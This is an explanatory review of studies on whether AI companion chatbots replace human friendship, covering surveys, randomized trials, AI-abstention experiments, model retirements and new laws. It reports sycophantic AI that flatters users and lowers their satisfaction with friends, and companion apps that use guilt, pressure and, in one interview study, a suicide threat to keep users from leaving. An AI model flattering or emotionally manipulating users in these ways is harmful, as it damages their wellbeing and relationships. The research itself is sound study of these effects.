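In a survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, about a third of US teenagers said they had discussed important or serious matters with AI companions instead of real people. The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) presented this as a preference for AI, but a teenager who once told a chatbot about a breakup may still prefer her friends, and might have told nobody if the chatbot hadn't been there.

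In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published a poll of adults. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that, among people who had taken personal or relationship questions to AI, more than half thought it helped them more than friends or relatives did. This finding covers only people who were already fairly open to asking AI for such advice. A person can also think a chatbot gives better advice and still prefer to talk to a friend. Most of the American AI companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center said they would rather talk to friends and family.

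None of these surveys shows whether anyone's friends heard from them less.

### How flattery changes the way friends seem

Ibrahim and colleagues measured preference, satisfaction and time in the same three-week trial, and ran several shorter experiments to find out why these might change. They first asked 228 people with a personal problem how much they wanted various kinds of support. People wanted much more emotional support (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and reassurance about their own worth (0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI, but they wanted practical advice equally from both.

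Then 391 other people discussed a problem with either a flattering AI or a neutral one. They rated the flattering AI higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and reassurance (by 0.73), but not for practical advice. A flattering AI therefore gives people more of what they normally look for in a friend.

In the next experiment, 592 people named the person they would usually go to with their problem, discussed it with one of the two AIs, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood than those who talked to the neutral one (0.18 standard deviations). This resembles what Fudenberg and Levine's model of temptation predicts, in which an easy option makes a harder one more difficult to choose. The flattering AI's users also felt more strongly that they had already talked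 the problem through enough (0.26), and about 60% of them would score above the neutral group's average on this measure.

Perhaps the simplest way a chatbot could replace a friend is by leaving people feeling that they have already talked enough. Someone who has spent half an hour telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister has less reason to phone anyone about it that night. But the evidence consists of predictions made right after a conversation, and nobody checked whether people went on to call anyone.

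The three-week trial came closer to checking. The table compares people who had the flattering AI with people who had the neutral one:

| What people reported | Difference, in standard deviations | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | −0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with their social interactions | −0.20 | No |
| How well other people understood them | −0.08 | Yes |
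| Time spent with others | −0.03 | Yes |

Satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main one. But they randomly assigned people to the two AIs, so the result is good evidence that flattery lowered satisfaction.

People who used the flattering AI did not clearly feel less understood by others than before. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for people who used the neutral AI. People with a smaller gap were also less satisfied with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the size of the gap was not randomly assigned. Someone who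 had a dull weekend with her friends, for example, might give lower ratings both to how well they understand her and to her social life.

People's conversations with their friends may also have actually gotten worse. The trial's prompts were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, and the flattering AI gave more self-centered advice than the other AIs did. Someone who hears twelve times in three weeks that they are right may become harder to get along with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or see that person's side less, but they had only one conversation with it.

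The result for time is reassuring but limited. With roughly 340 people in each group, the estimate could be off by about 0.15 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out a large fall in contact but not one nearly as big as the fall in satisfaction. Because the trial compares two chatbots, it also could not detect any loss of contact that both caused equally. If each of the twelve conversations lasted ten minutes, they would total two hours over three weeks, or less than six minutes a day, which people could easily take from television instead of from time with others.

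When Ibrahim and colleagues had people choose between AIs, the 54.6% who picked the flattering one tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that people can prefer an AI that makes their friends look slightly worse without being misled about how useful its advice is.

### A year with Character.AI

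People who use companion apps spend far more time with AI than participants in these trials do. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners or mentors. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the first survey, half had already used the app for more than a year.

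Heavy use tended to persist. Zhang and colleagues measured how intensely people used chatbots with seven questions, covering things such as daily time and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average at the start was, on average, 0.43 standard deviations above it a year later, other things being equal. Intense users were also more likely to use the chatbots for companionship later, whatever their original reason. But 108 of the 439 people, about a quarter, had quit. The persistence could come from state dependence, where past use itself leads to later use, or from selection, where people with a lasting taste for chatbots keep using them.

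In the follow-up survey, people also said how much time they had spent with others in person each day in the past week, on a six-step scale from under ten minutes to over three hours. These are the links with intensity of use, in standard deviations:

| Link | Size |
|---|---|
| More intense use and time with others in person | −0.17 |
| More time with others in person and well-being | about +0.14 |
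| More intense use and well-being, by way of time with others | −0.02 |
| More intense use and well-being, apart from time with others | −0.06 (chance could explain it) |

The third figure is roughly the product of the first two. People who used the chatbots for companionship also spent less time with others, by 0.14, as did people who told them more personal things, by 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that AI companions displace human contact and so lower well-being. They may be right, but they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey. If a woman spends two hours a day on Character.AI and one hour with people, they can't tell whether she used to spend three hours with people or has always spent one. Illness, a move or the end of a relationship could also have both reduced her contact and increased her use. And people who used the chatbots intensely at the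 start did not clearly have lower well-being a year later, after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for initial well-being and later use.

Another possibility is that some people quit the app because they had found a partner or made friends. That would link low use with plenty of human contact even if using the app had never caused anyone to lose a friend. Zhang and colleagues counted quitters as having zero use, but got similar results when they left quitters out, so quitting is not the main explanation.

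Losing 63% of the original participants is a bigger problem. Most had left the website where the researchers recruited them, but the people who came back were more often single, had lower well-being and had used the app less intensely at the start. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out that nobody can check without data from them.

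Even if AI use caused all of the reduced contact, the effect would be modest, because a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how much people saw others. Despite the small average effect, a few users could have withdrawn from everyone.

### Which comes first, loneliness or AI?

A single measurement of human contact can't show whether it fell before or after AI use rose. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year, which gave them better evidence about the order.

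The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. In the first analysis, which used a single question about emotional isolation, people who began using chatbots more for company later felt lonelier. In the second, which used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not clearly make people less connected.

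A single question probably reflects how someone feels that week, while a broad measure changes mainly when their relationships do. Taken at face value, the results mean that chatbot use made people feel more isolated without weakening their relationships much. This fits the three-week trial, in which satisfaction fell and time with others did not. But single questions give noisier answers, and Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, but more surprising and important that doing so may make them lonelier.

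If loneliness leads people to use chatbots more, and using chatbots more makes them lonelier, each could increase the other without either growing indefinitely. Suppose that each point of loneliness adds 0.2 points of chatbot use, and each point of use adds 0.2 points of loneliness. A bad month that makes a woman lonelier by one point raises her use by 0.2, which raises her loneliness by another 0.04, which raises her use by 0.008, and so on. Her loneliness rises by about 1.04 points in total, only 0.04 more than it would have without the chatbot. If both numbers were 0.8, it would rise by about 2.8 points. It would grow without limit only if the two numbers multiplied together came to one or more, and the results so far give no reason to think they are anywhere near that.

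In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different topics and voices and detected no significant effect of either on loneliness or on socializing with real people. Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less.

One would expect that combination if ChatGPT had met part of people's need for company. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so a change of season, or people answering the same questions differently the fourth time, could explain it equally well. Participants who chose to talk for longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano point out that all these links were very small, with coefficients of 0.06 or less. The links could also reflect selection, since lonely people may have had more to say.

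### When a chatbot fills a gap

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) reports other experiments, in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the effect was about as large as that of interacting with another person. It was larger than the effect of watching YouTube videos, and it recurred over a week of use. People underestimated how much the AI would help, which fits the account of learning from surprise.

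This is good evidence that AI can cause short-term relief. It is weaker evidence about friendship, because the human partner in such experiments is usually a stranger and a week is too short for friendships to lapse.

In a longer study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned first-semester students to exchange messages for two weeks with either a fellow student they didn't know or a supportive chatbot. Messaging the fellow student reduced loneliness more. The science writer Lila Metko concludes that AI may suit someone who needs an immediate lift, while human relationships are better at reducing loneliness in the long run. One reason may be that a fellow student can become a friend, while the chatbot stays the same throughout. That possibility matters more to first-semester students, who are surrounded by other people looking for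 friends, than it would to a housebound widow.

These results are compatible because the effect of using an AI depends on what people would have done without it. Take the woman who is upset ten times a month, four of them at night when nobody would answer. Suppose she gets 5 units of comfort from talking to a person, 2 from talking to a chatbot, and none from lying awake. Without a chatbot, she gets 30 units a month. If she uses one only on the four nights, she gets 38, but if she uses it every time, she gets 20. She loses 3 units each time she talks to the chatbot instead of a person, so she is still better off than without it if she does this no more than twice a month. An experiment that compares a chatbot with doing nothing measures the kind of gain she gets on the four nights, while one that compares it with a person measures the kind of loss she would have the other six times. Neither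 shows how often people use a chatbot in each of these situations in ordinary life.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial assigned people to use Replika or play word games for 21 days as part of their ordinary lives. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering areas such as friendships and belonging) or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game group, but the difference had gone by day 21.

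Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of substitution. But they asked whether people wanted "someone to talk to", support or company at that moment, and someone who wanted to get back to Replika could have said yes to all three. They also compared five measures on as many as four days each, so one or two differences could be due to chance.

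With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a fall in satisfaction like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. Its results still count against the idea that ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot does most people serious social harm within three weeks. Results from the five-week experiment that Suh and colleagues later followed up also count against this idea, because people who used a chatbot for emotional purposes increasingly said they liked spending time with other people. But this is a stated preference, which needs the same caution as a stated preference for AI.

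### What users report about their own lives

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published results from the largest recent survey, which asked roughly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their friendships. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

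At most 7% of the young people surveyed lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of them used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so at least four in five companion users had a close friend they saw in person. The survey can't show whether they saw that friend less than they used to.

Users of AI companions were lonelier than others, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use led to loneliness, or something else explains both. They also say their data do not establish whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. They concluded that online friendships mostly complement in-person ones, but it would be a mistake to extend this to AI, because online friends can meet in person.

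In the same survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found seeing someone in person. For many of them, using a chatbot may replace scrolling through TikTok. To find out, researchers would need to ask people what they gave up, as well as whether they saw their friends.

Most adults report no effect. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) surveyed 504 Americans in May. Among those who had used a chatbot, about 64% said chatbots had not changed their sense of social connection, 22% said chatbots had made it worse and 14% said chatbots had made it better. People are poor judges of what caused a feeling, and someone worried by news about AI might blame it for loneliness that has other causes. Still, the answers suggest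 any typical effect is too small for most people to notice.

### Who loses what

The evidence for substitution is strongest for advice and for how satisfying human contact feels. It holds for ordinary American adults who talk to a flattering AI about personal problems. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. A flattering AI also seems to substitute more for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. After talking to it, people expected more effort and felt less need to talk further mainly when the person they had in mind was a friend or family member.

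Nobody has shown that AI causes people to spend less time with others. Trials of people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day found no clear fall in time spent with others, although they could have missed a small one. People who spend an hour or more a day with a companion chatbot do spend less time with others, but researchers don't know how much time they spent with others before they started, so it's unclear whether the chatbot is the cause.

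If chatbots replace people for anyone, it is most likely heavy users who had few friends to begin with. An earlier study from the same Stanford group as the Character.AI research found lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). This could be a selection effect, because people with few friends and troubles serious enough to confide tend to be unhappy anyway. Guingrich and Graziano split their Replika users into two groups by vulnerability. The more vulnerable group, which had more loneliness and mental health problems, did not report larger effects on their relationships, but it had only 31 people.

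In Wang's model of a whole population, the outcome depended on how quickly AI use wears down relational capital. The trials provide only partial evidence on this. Over three weeks, flattery from AI made people slightly less satisfied with their relationships but had no clear effect on contact. Over several years, people who are slightly less satisfied with their friends might call them a little less, but no study has run long enough to find out.

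All of these studies also questioned only the person who used the AI. If the woman with the email stops telling her sister about her worries, her sister loses a confidante too. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but did not survey anyone's friends or relatives. Researchers could recruit people in pairs, give one of them a chatbot, and ask both every month how often they talk and who starts the conversation.

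Heavy use is harder to test directly, because few researchers would ask people to spend two hours a day with a companion chatbot for a year. Researchers can more easily ask some existing heavy users of AI to stop, as one two-week experiment did. If the chatbot had been taking the place of other people, those who stop should spend some of the freed time with others.

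## What happens when people stop using AI or are cut off

The most direct way to test for lock-in is to have people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and a comparison group of 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

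Few of the participants were looking for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group:

| What people reported | Difference, in standard deviations | Could chance easily explain it? |
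|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | No |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | No |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | No |
| Satisfaction with their social life | +0.14 | Possibly |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | No |

Mood and general well-being did not clearly change. Loneliness fell only slightly, so that about 54% of the two-week group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group, and about 57% at the later follow-up. In daily surveys, the gap between the groups in how many people participants talked to widened over the two weeks.

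About 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said their social interactions had improved, and about as many noticed little or no change. Nearly 8% mentioned turning to people for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. These requests often lead to a chat, so AI can reduce social contact even for people who don't confide in it.

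Earlier trials gave people a chatbot for a few minutes a day and found no clear fall in their contact with other people. Taking AI away from established users clearly increased their contact, which is the best evidence so far that AI use displaces time with others. This counts against the skeptics' expectation that AI mostly fills gaps when nobody is available. But the increase took less than two weeks, which supports their expectation that people can go back to their earlier habits.

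After people gave up AI, loneliness fell more among those with older ChatGPT accounts than among those with newer ones, while daily time on AI made no difference. If years of use had made people lose friends, long-standing users would have had fewer people to go back to and should have benefited less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a larger part of these users' routines, so giving it up changed more. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, and early adopters may have had more friends to begin with.

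### What two weeks can't show

The experiment included only people who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who would have refused, the people most likely to be locked in. People in the two-week group also earned up to $80 for abstaining, compared with $5.71 in the other group, and they knew they were giving up AI when they rated their own loneliness.

More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Of those who finished the two weeks, 19% had used AI at some point, which probably made the measured effects smaller than those of complete abstinence. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the later follow-up.

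At that follow-up, people from the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the others. ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. But the records' estimate of time spent was so imprecise that a fall as large as the reported one lies well within its margin of error, and the records leave out other AI products.

Even a real fall in use would not show that people had broken a habit. The heavy user in the earlier tipping model had a habit stock of 11.1 and a tipping point of 2.26. If each period is a week, two weeks without AI cut her stock to about 5.4, which is still above the tipping point, so her use gradually returns to its old level after she starts again. In the first two weeks back, she uses AI about a third less than before, and a researcher would have to follow her for several months to see her use recover.

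The lasting fall in loneliness is harder to dismiss, since it continued after people had gone back to AI. The hot stove effect may explain it. People who had stopped asking friends and colleagues for help had to ask again, and some may have found them more helpful than they remembered. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues didn't measure what people expected of their friends, but they could test it by asking people before and after the time without AI.

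People also showed no general withdrawal, since two weeks without AI did not make them feel worse on average. But most had lost help with work and searches, and someone who had lost her only confidant might feel very differently.

### People who try to quit by themselves

Accounts from people attached to companion chatbots are much less reassuring. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who ended a romance with an AI and then went back. One woman could not stay away for more than a few days because she had nobody else to tell when something fun happened. She compared the experience to taking drugs. Another participant went back after about a year because they were lonely, and expected to need AI less if they had a busier social life or a partner.

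These two cases probably have different causes. If a habit fades by 30% a month, only about 1% is left after a year, so the second person probably returned more because they were still lonely than because of past use. The woman who lasted a few days could have returned out of habit, craving or loneliness.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers repeatedly deleted Character.AI and reinstalled it days or weeks later, often because they felt low. This fits a habit triggered by mood, since the trigger remains after the app is deleted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* includes 79 Reddit entries about ways of quitting, 28 of which concerned simply using chatbots less or stopping. In 13 of these, the writer said it had helped, and in 15 the writer said it hadn't.

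We can't calculate a relapse rate from personal accounts of quitting AI, because people who quit easily seldom write about it. But the accounts do show that some people want to quit and repeatedly fail.

### When the company makes the change

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot, which forces all of its users to adjust at once. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) collected 30 such events. These events should be useful natural experiments because users don't choose their timing, but researchers have mostly studied what people wrote online afterward, which shows much more about their feelings than about what they did next.

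In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority took action against it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Users wrote more about mourning and mental health problems, and more of them mentioned refunds. The posts came from active Replika users, so they can't show how many people left, or whether those who left turned to friends or another app.

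The best documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people.

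The 0.1% figure understates how many people preferred the old model, since only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Most of the others got whichever model ChatGPT gave them.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. These figures may overstate lock-in, because people who had happily moved to Claude had little reason to keep posting under that hashtag.

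Some people moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, according to interviews in *Large Language Lovers* (2026). One of them found the companion much the same on Grok, though "maybe a little less poetic". Others tried to rebuild GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers use its models directly, so they still relied on OpenAI. Four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed the API version that was kept in line with ChatGPT's, leaving only older versions.

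Users lost more than companionship when GPT-4o was removed. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), they had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building work routines around it, and they felt that its removal wasted this effort. This loss is a switching cost of the same kind that kept typists on QWERTY.

On November 25, 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users could easily lie about their age and that some teenagers still got in. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), teenagers who used companion chatbots objected that age limits meant to prevent sexual content also took away comfort and creative play. No study appears to have tracked what the excluded teenagers did next.

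The age limit makes an unusually good comparison possible, but this opportunity has been missed. Users who are 17 and 11 months old are much like those who have just turned 18, except that only the older ones may chat freely. If the younger group saw more of their friends, losing access would be the likely reason. Users who gave false ages would hide some of the effect. If half the younger group kept chatting and losing access added 20 minutes a day with friends, the two groups would differ by only 10 minutes on average.

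### Fifteenth of July in China

The largest recent case is in China. On April 10, 2026, five state agencies issued rules for AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules took effect on July 15, and around that time ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qianwen shut down the custom AI characters that many people used as companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89 posts about the change on the social media site RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies.

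Some users kept their old accounts and waited for their companions to come back, while others copied their chat histories and character descriptions to services that were still running or to programs on their own computers. Copying the records often wasn't enough, and people complained that a companion no longer seemed to know what they had been through together, or that it used the same loving words without the warmth. Others felt that theirs had returned. Some gave up on the companion, and one user said goodbye and resolved to rely on themselves.

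Yuan and colleagues sorted what people wrote into 21 categories. One covers starting a relationship with a new AI, but none covers turning to friends or family. None of the eight themes in Wu's study concerned going back to people either. This is weak evidence that few did, because both studies looked at places where people gathered to save their companions. Still, switching to another AI is clearly common among the most attached users, which suggests that some are locked in to AI in general rather than to one product.

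How a service ends may affect how well people move on. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a loss was reversible kept trying to repair their companion, sometimes while admitting it was hopeless, but users who thought the loss was final tended to accept it. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it gave users good reason to think protest could work again. A company that is sure of its decision would probably do better to announce it early, let people save their records and not reverse it.

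### Chatbots that make it hard to say goodbye

Some apps try to stop people from leaving, even temporarily. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps. A language model wrote the user's messages, and each conversation had only four exchanges before the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user in the conversation. The sixth, Flourish, a well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so companion apps can evidently operate without these tactics.

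The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied how it replied to the goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time people stayed | Extra messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
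|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People kept chatting because they were curious or wanted to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the people had said again that they were leaving. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. The researchers didn't test the other replies this way, and they think guilt tactics could work better after much longer or more intimate conversations.

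Staying 82 seconds longer is far from lock-in. Someone who fell for the "one more thing" trick every night would lose about eight hours a year, and most people would presumably stop falling for it. The harsher tactics made people want to quit the app, so they could even help people leave for good. Competition should discourage those tactics, but it gives companies no reason to drop the "one more thing" trick, which kept people longest and did not put them off.

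Long relationships may involve stronger pressure to stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

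Chen and Hiniker argue that the apps exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. De Freitas similarly argues that users come to feel responsible for a companion that seems to have feelings, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. Guilt played no part in the 15-minute experiment, but it could grow over a year. If it does, it is a switching cost that comes from the person's own past use, as lock-in requires. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this is. The chats also don't show that anyone designed the threats, since a language model trained on human writing could write like a desperate lover without being instructed to.

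### What each view recommends

The views differ on why people stay, so they recommend different remedies:

| View | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Explain the risks before people start, give long notice before withdrawing a service, and make friends easier to reach |
| Rational addiction with present bias | Let people set limits on their own future use |
| Learned habit | Make chatbots less flattering, disrupt the cues for using them, and get people to try human company again |
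| Increasing returns | Let people take their history elsewhere, and help groups of people change together |
| Little lock-in | Leave satisfied users alone and improve the alternatives |

The abstention experiment somewhat supports having people try human company again. It also suggests that taking two weeks off from AI could help, which needs no law. The case for long notice before a model is retired is weaker. Posts under #keep4o surged after OpenAI announced the retirement and peaked when the model was retired, so at least the most vocal users did not spend those two weeks gradually cutting back. But posts are a poor measure of use, and two weeks is short notice for someone with a habit of more than a year.

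### What the law requires

New York and California both passed laws on AI companions in 2025. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, compared them and found that both require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI, respond to crises and protect minors. New York's law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a person. California's law, Senate Bill 243, requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Xin and colleagues conclude that existing law and bargaining with the industry limited how far the states could go in regulating emotional addiction, especially among adults.

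China's rules go further, prohibiting companies from encouraging emotional dependence that damages a user's real relationships and banning virtual partners and relatives for minors. Companies must remind users after every two hours of continuous use, warn those who seem to rely on the service too much, let people copy their chat history and announce in advance when a service will close. The rules set no minimum notice period and don't require the copied history to work anywhere else. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't prove the rules caused the shutdowns, since other companion services kept running with new restrictions.

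Reminders triggered by long sessions would miss most people in this research. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

### Remedies nobody has tested

Shi and colleagues want regulators to look at how a person's use develops over time instead of at single conversations, and want the law to clearly cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. They propose telling new users that AI may change whom they turn to for support, and notifying people when a conversation moves from a task to their feelings. They would limit how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, and have it regularly encourage people to share their worries with a friend, relative or professional. Companies would stop using engagement to shape emotional conversations, and the largest would publish independent audits.

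No published trial appears to have tested these measures on AI support, but the evidence on how reliance develops suggests which might work. A warning at the start should help people who misjudge their own risk, as in Orphanides and Zervos's model. But it may not change what they do, since parents in a study by Bursztyn and colleagues were willing to pay just as much for AI after learning of its harms.

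A notice that the conversation has turned emotional could surprise someone who is talking to an AI out of habit and make her reconsider, but by the tenth time it would no longer surprise her. It could also make a distressed person feel she had done something wrong by opening up, at an hour when she has nobody else to talk to.

Limiting memory looks less promising, since memory did little to increase attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Memory probably matters more in relationships that have lasted years, judging by the Chinese users who found that a companion without it felt like a stranger. If so, a limit would hurt people who are already attached and do little to prevent new attachments.

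Encouraging people to talk to someone they know comes closest to what seems to have helped in the abstention experiment, but a line of text is a much weaker intervention than blocking a website. A company could test it by showing the suggestion to a random half of its users who bring up personal problems. A month after the suggestions stopped, it would ask both halves how often they had confided in someone and how lonely they felt. To reliably detect a fall in loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, the company would need survey answers from about 1,600 people in each half, which is a large sample for a university but a very small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.
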